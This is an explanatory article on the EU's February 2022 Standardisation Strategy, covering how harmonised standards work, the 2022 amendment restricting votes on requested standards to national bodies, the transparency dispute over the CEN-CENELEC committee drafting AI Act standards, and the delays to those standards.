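# The EU Standardisation Strategy of February 2022 and its priority for AI standards

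## What harmonised standards are and what the Commission proposed in February 2022

The EU Standardisation Strategy is a policy document that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 2 February 2022. It sets out how Europe should produce technical standards faster, who should decide on them, and how Europeans could gain more influence in the international committees that write them. The strategy matters for artificial intelligence because the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, follows the usual pattern of EU product law. The Act states in general terms what a high-risk AI system (one that could seriously affect people's safety or rights) must achieve, and technical standards supply the detail.

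The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated use. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised organisation adopts at the Commission's request, to help firms apply EU product legislation. The European Commission's *An EU Strategy on Standardisation* (2022) puts the number of harmonised standards at more than 3,600. Only about a fifth of European standards result from Commission requests, according to the European Parliament's *European standardisation* (2015).

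This division of labour dates from a 1985 policy called the New Approach. The case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains that, under this policy, legislators write only the "essential requirements" that a product must meet in the general interest. They leave the technical definition to private organisations of experts and business representatives.

### From request to citation

Only three organisations can receive a Commission request: CEN, which covers most products and services, CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. All three are bodies under private law. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standardisation bodies, such as DIN for Germany, and a company that wants to influence their work normally goes through the body of its own country. By 2019 CEN and CENELEC each had 34 members, some from outside the EU and the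 European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Companies and other organisations join ETSI directly and take part in its technical work, which is why the Commission's 2022 proposal on voting rights was aimed mainly at ETSI. However, ETSI supplies few harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of the Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2022) counts 1,009 new submissions from the three organisations between 2018 and 2020, of which only 34 came from ETSI.

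A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission. Each year the Commission publishes a work programme listing the standards it intends to request, though in urgent cases it can request one that isn't listed. It consults the standardisation organisations, a committee of member states, and the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. It then adopts a decision that sets what the standard must cover and the deadline.

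The organisation has one month to accept or refuse the request. Of the 44 requests that the Commission issued from 2015 to 2020, the organisations refused six, sometimes because they thought the deadline was unworkable, and in other cases because they disagreed with a requirement or did not think the law needed the standard.

If the organisation accepts, a technical committee drafts the text and tries to reach consensus on it. Commission officials may observe and explain what the legislation means, but they do not draft. The Commission has also paid outside consultants to check drafts against EU law, and up to December 2021 only 27.58% of their assessments were positive. That figure understates how many standards eventually pass, because the consultants assess a single standard two to four times and a draft can fail early but pass later. The organisation then adopts the finished text, and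 the national bodies must withdraw any conflicting national standards. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the strategy, reprinted by EUbusiness, one European standard replaces 34 national ones.

At this point firms can buy and use the standard, but it has no legal effect. The organisation still has to submit it to the Commission, which assesses whether the text meets the request and satisfies the legislation behind it. If it does, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. By December 2021 the Commission had cited 576 of the 1,009 submissions just mentioned and rejected 371, and the rest were still pending.

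Once a standard is cited, anyone who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For example, a law might require that a cutting machine not injure its operator, and a cited standard might specify how far a guard must stand from the blade. If a manufacturer builds the guard to that distance, authorities presume that its machine meets the requirement, and the manufacturer does not have to prove this independently. Another manufacturer may leave out the guard and fit a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near. It can also sell its machine, but it must produce its own evidence that the sensor protects the operator as the law requires. The standard is therefore voluntary, though most firms find it much easier to follow it.

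If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a standard falls short of the law, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. The Commission recorded 23 such objections from 2015 to 2020, and they took an average of 1,084 days to resolve.

### The James Elliott judgment

The EU Court of Justice case *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) changed the long-held assumption among lawyers that harmonised standards, which are voluntary and privately written, stood outside EU law. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, to a specification that called for 225 mm of compacted stone under the floors, and Irish Asphalt had supplied the stone. Cracks in the floors and ceilings then made the building unusable. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued. The Irish High Court traced the damage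 to pyrite, a mineral that contains sulphur, and found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242:2002. CEN had written that standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission had cited it in 2003. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court whether it had jurisdiction to interpret such a standard.

The Court held that it did. It relied on its earlier case law, which allows it to interpret measures that implement EU law even when the body that adopted them is not an EU institution and the measures are not binding. A product that meets a cited standard has the presumption of conformity and can circulate throughout the EU, and member states may not impose extra requirements on it. The Court concluded from these effects that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". A manufacturer may prove compliance by other means, but in the Court's view that option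 did not cancel the standard's legal effects. The Court also relied on the Commission's supervision of the process. A private organisation drafts the standard, while the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work and decides on publication.

In the dispute over the stone, the EU Court of Justice found that EN 13242:2002 did not bind Irish judges on how or when a party to a contract must prove that the stone was defective, because the EU legislation on construction products governed access to the market.

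Commentators focused on the wider principle in the *James Elliott Construction* judgment. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, read the judgment as extending the Court's jurisdiction and paving the way for closer dealings between judges and standard-setters. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, wrote that the judgment had set off a "serious crisis of faith" in the old view of standards, and they expected the Court to take a more active part in reviewing the legality of standards. In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control and accountability.

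The judgment made it matter more who writes standards, because if a cited standard is part of EU law, the people who vote on it help settle what the law requires in practice. Those people are unelected, and in ETSI some of them vote for companies with headquarters outside the EU. The judgment also put pressure on the Commission, because the Court's reasoning relies on supervision that someone has to carry out. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission listed what it had changed since the ruling. It had revised its template for requests, written guidance for the officials who check standards before citation, and moved citations from the part of the Official Journal for communications to the part for legislation. Closer checking presumably takes longer, which conflicts with the wish for faster standards.

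The scope of the phrase "part of EU law" was still unsettled in 2022. In the strategy, the European Commission interpreted it narrowly, saying that cited standards are part of EU law "for the purposes of interpretation". This proved too narrow in March 2024, when the Court ruled, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, that an overriding public interest justified disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for cited standards but maintains that drafts and committee papers remain outside EU law, since a standard has no legal effect before citation.

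### The strategy's diagnosis and its measures

In February 2022 the Commission's main complaint was that the European system often delivers standards too late, especially in new technologies, and so loses the advantage of setting them first. It described private consortia, many led by non-European companies, as "leaner and faster". It also complained that governments outside the EU had grown more assertive in international committees and were using standards to give their own industries an edge. It said other regions had taken the lead in lithium batteries, facial recognition and digital twins (virtual models of physical objects), often with solutions that clash with EU values and rules. Its other worries were that some multinationals held too many votes inside the European organisations and that a generation of experts was about to retire.

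The Commission supported its point about other regions with examples but gave no counts. Its evidence of slowness is firmer. The implementation report published the same day includes figures, though only for the last stage of the process. The organisations took a median of 100 days to hand over a standard after adopting it. The Commission then took a median of 238 days to cite a standard in 2018, 292 days in 2019 and 108 days in 2021. Through 2020, the Commission was the slower party at this stage. The report has no figure for the time committees spend drafting, where one would expect most of the delay.

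The remedies fall into five groups, which the European Commission's *New approach to enable global leadership of EU standards* (2022) lists in a press release:

1. To set priorities earlier, the Commission named six "standardisation urgencies" and promised a High-Level Forum of governments, standards bodies, industry, civil society and academia. A Chief Standardisation Officer would coordinate the work inside the Commission.
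2. On governance, it proposed to reserve key votes on requested standards to national bodies and called on the three organisations to offer reforms of their own by the end of 2022. It also announced an evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 and a common approach to the technical rules it may write itself when standards are missing.
3. Abroad, it wanted member states and national bodies to coordinate their positions in international committees, and it offered to fund standardisation projects in Africa and in countries near the EU.
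4. For research, it planned a "Standardisation Booster", a service to help EU-funded researchers test whether their results could feed into a standard, and a code of practice.
5. To replace the experts about to retire, it would promote university teaching and training in standardisation.

The strategy was one of four documents that the Commission issued that day, none of which was binding at the time. It is a communication, in which the Commission announces what it plans to do and asks others to help. The implementation report reviews how the 2012 rules had worked. The third document, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2022), contained the change to voting and is the only part of the package that became binding law. The European Parliament's *European standards and European standardisation deliverables* (2022) explains that the proposal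 could become law only if Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, both agreed. They did so within the year. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2480* (2022) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 19 December 2022 and entered into force on 8 January 2023.

The fourth document was the European Commission's *The 2022 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2022). Regulation 1025/2012 requires the Commission to adopt such a programme every year, but the contents are statements of intent. Each standard listed still needs a formal request, which the standardisation organisation may refuse. The 2022 programme listed 69 planned requests, up from 22 the year before, according to *2022 annual programme for standardisation published* (2022), a notice from Eurovent, the ventilation and cooling industry's trade association. One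 of these concerned AI, and the Commission's later *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) for AI standards cites point 63 of the programme's annex as the place where the plan was announced.

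## Whether the strategy made AI standards an urgent priority

The Commission did not include AI among the areas that the strategy called urgent. Its work programme, published the same day, did include a plan to request AI standards. The idea that AI was officially urgent comes from a draft that Commission officials circulated ten months later, in which they appear to have placed AI under the wrong heading.

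### The six urgencies

In the strategy, the European Commission defines "standardisation urgencies" as areas where the EU needs standards in the coming years to avoid strategic dependencies and to show global leadership in green and digital technologies. A strategic dependency is, roughly, reliance on foreign suppliers for something the EU economy cannot easily do without. The Commission named six such areas:

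- COVID-19 vaccine and medicine production, where standards could help remove obstacles to manufacturing
- the recycling of critical raw materials
- clean hydrogen, including the supply chain around it
- low-carbon cement, because of the emissions it could save
- the certification of chips as secure, authentic and reliable
- data standards, to help organisations share and reuse data through the EU's planned "data spaces"

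Along with the label, the Commission made political promises to issue requests for these standards, involve the affected industries in good time and provide some of the funding. It also asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to put this work first.

AI arguably fitted the definition, since it is a digital technology in which the EU wanted to lead. It was probably left out because of how the Commission drew up the list. The Commission started from an analysis of strategic dependencies in its updated industrial strategy of 2021, then added suggestions from industrial alliances, which bring companies and governments together around a particular technology. That method tends to pick out materials and components that Europe might run short of. The need for AI standards came instead from a law that the Commission had proposed and that companies would need help to follow. This doesn't fully explain the omission,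 because data standards made the list, and countries don't run short of those either.

### What the Commission said about AI that day

The strategy mentions AI three times, always in passing. In a footnote, the Commission lists the proposed AI Act with its proposals on batteries, machinery and the hydrogen and gas market as laws that would let it write technical rules itself if suitable standards were missing. In the chapter on skills, it names AI, data protection and cybersecurity as subjects in which standards committees will need new expertise. It also mentions facial recognition when complaining that other regions are taking the lead.

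The Commission comes closest to treating AI as a strategic problem in that complaint, but its proposed remedy is better coordination between member states, national bodies and companies, not a particular AI standard.

Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, gave AI more prominence in the Commission's press release. She said that protecting data in artificial intelligence and securing mobile devices against hacking both "rely on standards", and that these standards must be in line with democratic values. EUbusiness followed her emphasis, opening its report by describing a strategy to counter external dependencies and "threats from artificial intelligence and hacking". But further down the press release, the Commission repeated its six urgencies without adding AI. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, said in the same release that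 the strategy made the Commission's priorities "crystal-clear".

### Point 63 of the work programme

The best evidence for calling AI an urgency is recital 5 of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), which officials circulated for comment on 5 December 2022. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a legal act. This one places point 63, the AI entry in the annex to the 2022 work programme, in a table titled "Standardisation urgencies set by the Commission on the Standardisation strategy". A reader of this draft alone would conclude that AI was an urgency.

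The annex, however, does not list AI standards among the strategy's urgencies. The European Commission's *Roczny program prac Unii w zakresie normalizacji europejskiej na 2022 r* (2022), the Polish edition of the work programme in the Official Journal of 8 February 2022, contains two tables. The first, covering points 1 to 8, has a heading that translates as "Standardisation urgencies set out in the Communication on the standardisation strategy". The second, covering points 9 to 69, lists other actions that the Commission considered necessary and suitable to support EU law and policy. "Safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" is point 63, in the second table.

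The first table has eight entries, although the strategy has six urgencies, because the Commission split hydrogen into two entries and added a general review of existing standards. It also narrowed some of the subjects, so that "data standards" became standards for smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) in data spaces. AI appears in two entries, but only as background. One mentions the EU's target of having 75% of companies use digital tools such as cloud computing, AI or big data. The other mentions that companies could pool data to train machine-learning algorithms. So the Commission was not asking for a standard on AI, although AI developers might benefit from an urgent standard on data.

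The annex probably had the same layout when the Commission first issued it on 2 February. In the English text of its notice from that day, the Commission lists the same eight subjects as urgencies, none of which is AI, and then explains that the annex contains actions "in addition to the urgencies".

The simplest explanation is that the officials who drafted the request mistook the heading at the top of the annex for the title of the whole document. They made another small mistake in a footnote to the same recital, citing the work programme as COM(2022) 546 instead of C(2022) 546, which belongs to a different series of Commission documents. The draft also had little authority. According to its cover page, the Commission had not adopted or endorsed the text, which contained only the preliminary views of officials.

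A better argument for the urgency reading rests on what the Commission did. Frost (2022), who chaired the ETSI group that coordinates work on AI, reported in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence* that the Commission had already sent the standards organisations a first draft of the AI request by 1 June 2022, four months after the work programme came out. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, which did not enter into force until August 2024. In the December draft, the officials acknowledged that the Commission might have to amend the request once the Act was final. The Commission evidently thought it had little time, since it started asking for standards before it knew what the law would require.

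The Commission cared about AI standards but left them off its list of urgent priorities. It planned them to support a proposed law, and it began preparing the request for them early.

### What the listing did in law

The difference between the two tables had almost no legal effect. Under Article 8 of Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission must identify strategic priorities in its work programme, but every entry is only a statement of intent. The exception for urgent requests outside the programme made no difference to the eight urgencies, because the Commission had already listed them. Chip certification, at point 7, and AI, at point 63, therefore both still needed a formal request, which the standards organisations could refuse.

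The entry on AI was also too vague to work from. The column that should describe the planned standards instead refers to establishing rules for the sale and use of AI systems in the EU, which was the purpose of the AI Act itself. The European Commission then lists the subjects the requirements should cover: risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not specify a deadline, the number of standards or the organisation that should write them.

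The listing did give public notice that AI standards were coming. Companies and national bodies could begin looking for experts, and officials could cite the listing when they drafted the standardisation request. The Commission adopted that request on 22 May 2023 (the date given in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *M/593*), more than fifteen months after the listing.

### AI in the later work programmes

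After 2022 the Commission stopped using the strategy's "urgencies" in its work programmes and began to mark some entries as "policy priorities". It also changed how it chose them. The High-Level Forum that the strategy had promised was created in January 2023, and one of its tasks is to advise the Commission on which entries deserve priority, though the Commission makes the decision. The strategy gave the Forum several other tasks, such as anticipating future needs, coordinating how Europeans represent their interests in international committees and improving training.

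*The 2024 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (European Commission, 2024) defines policy priorities as standards that support critical EU policies and deserve "particular attention", including faster procedures. The Commission chose eight. Quantum technologies, critical raw materials, hydrogen, and cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements continued from 2023. The new priorities were data sharing, digital identity, heat pumps and air conditioners, and charging points for electric vehicles. In the presentation *Annual Union Work Programme on Standardisation 2024*, Batta (2024), a Commission policy officer, quotes Breton as saying that the programme would strengthen Europe's role in strategic areas "from raw materials to quantum".

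The 2024 programme included AI as Action 15, without priority status. The European Commission's *The 2025 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2025) again included AI without priority status, as Action 11. Its priorities were bio-based materials, raw materials for car batteries, materials for small nuclear reactors, data sharing, the digital identity wallet, and quantum technology together with encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

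| Work programme | Planned actions | Urgencies or priorities | Entry on AI | What the entry covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 | 8 entries, not AI | Point 63 | Safety and trustworthiness of AI systems |
| 2024 | 72 | 8 priorities, not AI | Action 15 | A revised request, with biometric identification and energy use among the subjects |
| 2025 | 78 | 6 priorities, not AI | Action 11 | High-risk systems, duties of providers of general-purpose models, energy use |

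The entry on AI therefore grew, but its status stayed the same. By 2025 it also covered the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The 2022 entry did not mention these models.

It is unclear why AI never became a priority in these programmes. The Commission did not say in either notice what the Forum had recommended, so the notices don't show whether anyone there argued for AI. One possible reason is that priority status would have achieved less for AI, since CEN and CENELEC had already accepted the 2023 request and were working on it, and Action 15 was a plan to revise an existing request.

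The Commission made standards for the Cyber Resilience Act a priority in 2023 and again in 2024, when that Act was still only a proposal. Like the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act sets general requirements for a wide range of digital products and relies on standards for the detail. The Commission could therefore have made AI standards a priority too. Reserving priority status for industrial supply chains, and leaving standards for digital product laws to the ordinary list, does not explain why it didn't.

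Action 15 led to a new request, but the Commission did not adopt it until June 2025, some sixteen months after announcing the revision. In its recitals, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) traces the plan to Action 15 of the 2024 programme and does not mention urgencies. The new request replaced the 2023 request, partly because the AI Act was now final and partly because the work had fallen well behind schedule.

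## Who may vote on standards that the Commission requests

The change to voting rights that the Commission proposed in February 2022 applies to all standards that the Commission requests, including those for AI. It relates to two separate worries about non-EU influence. One is about multinational companies, which held large numbers of votes in ETSI. The other is about national standards bodies from outside the European Economic Area (EEA), such as those of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey, which belong to CEN and CENELEC and vote there alongside the bodies of EU countries.

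In the strategy, the European Commission complained only about companies. It wrote that decision-making in the three organisations, "in particular in ETSI", gave some corporate interests uneven power, and that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. The law that followed also restricts foreign national bodies.

### How ETSI's members voted before the reform

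Before the reform, a company's number of votes in the General Assembly, ETSI's highest authority, depended on its worldwide turnover from electronic communications (ETSI, 2021). A small firm, a university or a trade association had one vote. A company with a turnover of up to €135 million had two, and the number rose in steps to 45 for a turnover above €8 billion.

A corporate group could also hold several memberships. It could pay a small contribution for each extra membership, which brought one more vote, or divide its turnover among its subsidiaries, each of which then voted with its own weight. Under the second option, a group with two subsidiaries that each had a turnover above €8 billion could have held 90 votes.

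The Commission's claim therefore describes the rules accurately. By bodies that represent all stakeholders, the Commission probably meant national standardisation bodies. On the scale that ETSI published for 2025, a national standards organisation has three votes and the largest company has 29. But a company's votes depended on its turnover, so a European telecoms group had as many as an American or Chinese group of the same size, and the complaint was more about corporate power than foreign power.

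ETSI already left the adoption of European standards, including harmonised standards, to national delegations. Each delegation's vote had a weight between 3 and 29, depending on its country, and a standard needed 71% of the votes cast. Companies voted on other matters, such as general policy, priorities in the work programme, and "ETSI Standards", a separate type of document that ETSI could adopt without a national vote. Companies also sat in the technical committees, which decided to start work on a harmonised standard and approved the draft before it went to the national bodies. A multinational had its best chance to shape a harmonised standard in these committees.

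### What the 2022 amendment requires

Parliament approved the amendment on 22 November 2022 and the Council on 8 December, ten months after the Commission proposed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) changes only Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, which covers standardisation requests.

A new condition in Article 10(1) allows the Commission to send a request to a standardisation organisation only if that organisation complies with a new paragraph, 2a. Under paragraph 2a, only representatives of national standardisation bodies may take three kinds of decision on requested work:

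- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request
- whether to accept the new work items needed to fulfil it (a work item is a project to write or revise a particular standard)
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard or other document

An organisation that ignores these rules loses its right to receive requests, and therefore its special status, but it is not fined. The legislators delayed the amendment's application until 9 July 2023 to give the organisations time to change their internal rules.

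The adopted law is narrower than the Commission's description of its proposal. In the strategy, the European Commission said that national delegates from the EU and the EEA must hold the decision-making power "in each stage of the development" of a requested standard. The law reserves three decisions for these delegates but leaves out much of the work in between, including drafting, the handling of comments and a committee's judgement that a text is ready for a vote. Companies and other groups may still give advisory opinions on the three decisions.

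The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 7 that they wanted standards bodies from outside the EEA, including those of countries that hope to join the EU, to keep taking part in the work. But their participation "should not prevent the adoption" of a decision that the bodies of EU and EEA countries support. A Turkish or British delegate can therefore argue against a requested standard in meetings but cannot help to block it.

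The rules rest on an assumption, stated in recital 6, that national bodies are "best placed" to look after the EU's interests and the public interest. That is debatable, since a multinational with a German subsidiary can send experts to DIN's committees. The Commission also had doubts about how open these bodies were. In the strategy, it announced a peer review among member states and national bodies to find ways of involving more small firms, civil society groups and users.

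### Two votes worked through

The national voting weights in ETSI's 2021 rules illustrate the effect of excluding non-EEA bodies. The rules give 41 national delegations a total of 433 votes. The 29 delegations from EEA countries hold 333, and the other 12 hold 100. If every eligible delegation votes, a standard needs 308 votes to reach 71% when all delegations count, and 237 when only EEA delegations do.

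If all the EEA delegations support a standard, the 12 non-EEA delegations cannot block it, because the EEA delegations hold 333 votes, or 76.9% of the full total. The non-EEA delegations can block it if one large EEA country joins them. For example, if Spain, with 27 votes, and all the non-EEA delegations oppose a standard, it fails among the full membership by two votes, even though more than nine-tenths of the EEA votes support it.

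Non-EEA votes can also get a standard adopted. If Germany, France, Italy and Spain opposed a standard and all other members supported it, the four countries' 114 votes would be enough to defeat it in a count of EEA members but not in a count of all members.

| Hypothetical vote | All 41 delegations | EEA delegations only |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and all non-EEA delegations against | 306 of 433 in favour (70.7%): fails | 306 of 333 in favour (91.9%): passes |
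| Germany, France, Italy and Spain against | 319 of 433 in favour (73.7%): passes | 219 of 333 in favour (65.8%): fails |

Recital 7 covers only the first kind of case, in which foreign bodies block a standard. Article 10(2a) also prevents the second kind, because it reserves the decision "exclusively" to national standardisation bodies.

Both examples, however, would have had the same outcome under ETSI's 2021 rules. After each vote on a European standard, ETSI made a separate count of the votes from countries in the EU and EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), and this count decided whether those countries adopted the standard. With Switzerland's ten votes included, the standard in the first example would have passed with 89.2%, and the one in the second would have failed with 66.8%. For the final vote on a harmonised standard, the reform therefore did little more in ETSI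 than remove Switzerland from the deciding count. It made more difference to the decision to start work, which technical committees had previously made, and to requested documents other than European standards, on which companies had voted directly.

### How the three organisations adapted

CEN and CENELEC had no company votes to remove, so they only had to separate EEA members from the rest. CEN-CENELEC (2023) told its committee officers that the Technical Boards, which oversee the technical work, had agreed unanimously on how to do this. Only EEA members take the three reserved decisions on requested work, and this applies to decisions launched from 10 July 2023. The boards said that they wanted to keep all members "deeply involved" in European standardisation. Their unanimity suggests that the non-EEA members did not think the loss worth opposing, or saw that without an agreement CEN and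 CENELEC would lose the Commission's requests.

CEN and CENELEC had until June 2023 to answer the first AI request, so they probably accepted it shortly before the new rule applied. The rule does cover the replacement request of June 2025 and the adoption of the AI standards.

ETSI had more to change, and by December 2023 it had taken requested standards out of its ordinary procedure for European standards (ETSI, 2023). Under its current rules, a National Standardisation Bodies Group has its own tasks on requests (ETSI, 2026). The General Assembly no longer approves requested standards or settles disputes about their drafts, and company votes on documents for EU regulatory use no longer cover anything related to a request.

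ETSI also changed its company voting rules more generally. If several members of one corporate group vote, only the last vote counts, so a group can no longer gain extra votes through its subsidiaries. On the 2025 scale, the largest companies have 29 votes and the smallest members have three, a ratio of about ten to one, down from 45 to one.

Companies cannot vote on a requested standard, but they have some influence over the work. The General Assembly approves the terms of reference of the National Standardisation Bodies Group, which deals with requested standards, and appoints its chair, though the group itself makes the proposal. Companies have weighted votes on such appointments.

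The reform also removed some votes that the Commission had not complained about. Universities, small firms and user associations had individual votes in ETSI, and these no longer count for work that the Commission requests. Consumer groups and trade unions can advise and help draft standards but, like multinationals, they cannot vote on the three reserved decisions.

### Who writes the AI standards

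The amendment does not determine who drafts the text that the national bodies vote on. JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the AI standards. National bodies appoint its experts, who may work for technology companies, consultancies, universities or charities, but the public cannot see who employs them.

From December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying in Brussels, pressed the Commission on whether a process without public minutes or a list of participants allowed enough democratic control. The Commission answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standardisation and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which participants hear at the start of each meeting. But under the same code, participants who use information from outside the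 official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent.

In May 2025 the group asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that cited standards are part of EU law, as the Court had held in *James Elliott*, and that a few large companies dominated the work on AI. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September and asked to inspect the Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025).

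In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail but maintained that the standards organisations were responsible for the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They attended meetings and reviewed drafts but had no vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft AI standard and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail.

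The Commission was less convincing on affiliations. Five officials from that unit, and a few colleagues elsewhere, could log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents, but for each expert it shows only the national body that appointed them. So the Commission was supervising a committee without an official record of whom its members worked for, and could not easily have checked the claim that large companies dominated it.

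Against that claim, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence of balance, but the inclusion of independents weakens it. A self-employed consultant could presumably count as independent while working for a technology company, and Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about undisclosed clients, among other things. A head count also doesn't show who writes most of the text. A large company can pay an expert to work on a standard for years, which few charities can afford.

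The Commission had better evidence that other interests have a real place in the committee. All four of the interest groups that the EU funds to take part in standardisation follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which covers some of the main standards for the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. Their budgets are modest, though. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, not just AI. The Commission also acknowledged that these organisations think uneven participation at national level limits their influence in Europe. This matters more since the 2022 amendment, because the national bodies now take the decisions.

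### Access to standards and to the papers behind them

The dispute over minutes and affiliations depended partly on the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling of March 2024. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. EU law on access to documents lets the Commission refuse a request if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. The Court found such an interest in the rule of law, which requires free access to EU law.

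Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to extend this reasoning from the finished standard to the process that produces it. The European Commission refused, arguing that drafts and minutes have no legal effect. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, the consultation before adoption.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that the judgment does not require disclosure of the papers. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. There might still be an overriding public interest in disclosing those on other grounds, such as the effect of AI standards on fundamental rights.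 The public enquiry does not meet the concern either, because a reader of the draft still cannot tell who proposed a weak requirement or who that person worked for.

Anjinho decided Corporate Europe Observatory's case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho nevertheless supported some of the changes the organisation wanted. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency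 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised these suggestions.

The Commission can act on the suggestions through the terms it writes for each request. Its current AI request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. It could ask for a breakdown of affiliations in the same way, though the organisations might refuse the request. A legal duty to disclose affiliations would be firmer than a term in a request. In 2022 Parliament and the Council made eligibility for requests depend on who votes, and they could also have made it depend on disclosing who drafts the standards. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 gives them another chance to add that condition.

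## The AI standards the Commission requested, their delay and the fallback

The AI request is a good test of the strategy's promise of timely standards, because the law that relied on them had a fixed starting date. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects by April 2025. It cited the first one in October 2026, after Parliament and the Council had postponed the duties the standards were supposed to explain.

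### The ten subjects and the first deadline

Commission officials issued a first draft of the request on 20 May 2022, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. They wanted the standards ready when the AI Act began to apply, which they then expected around the end of 2024. The list of subjects has stayed the same since the draft of December 2022:

- risk management
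- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through automatic logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management by the companies that provide AI systems, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment (how to check that a system meets the requirements)

These subjects are hard to standardise. The officials wanted "objectively verifiable criteria" for reducing risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, mainly in general standards that would suit every kind of high-risk system. A recruitment tool and a medical device, for example, would both have to follow the same text on human oversight.

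The Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, which had told it that the work fell within their field. The Commission acknowledged that ETSI also had relevant expertise, especially in security. The December draft required CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI about contributing to the cybersecurity standard, to the security aspects of the other standards, and to any specifications for particular types of AI. If they could not agree on ETSI's role, they had to explain why. The articles of the final decision require CEN and CENELEC to cover ETSI's work in their work programme, where appropriate, and to explain in their reports how they have taken it into account.

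Neither text explains why ETSI did not receive the request itself, but company voting at ETSI is a likely reason. The Commission had singled out ETSI for criticism in the strategy, and the 2022 amendment, which removed company votes on requested work, applied only from July 2023, seven weeks after the Commission adopted the request.

The final decision, the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), moved the deadline from 31 January to 30 April 2025. It describes the AI standards as strategically important for the EU. It also repeats the draft's mistake of placing point 63 of the 2022 work programme among the strategy's urgencies.

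### The replacement request of June 2025

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission. The following April, they told Euronews that they would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission nevertheless adopted its replacement request on 23 June 2025 with a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later. Officials may have chosen the date earlier, since they had to consult several bodies before adopting the request. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline too.

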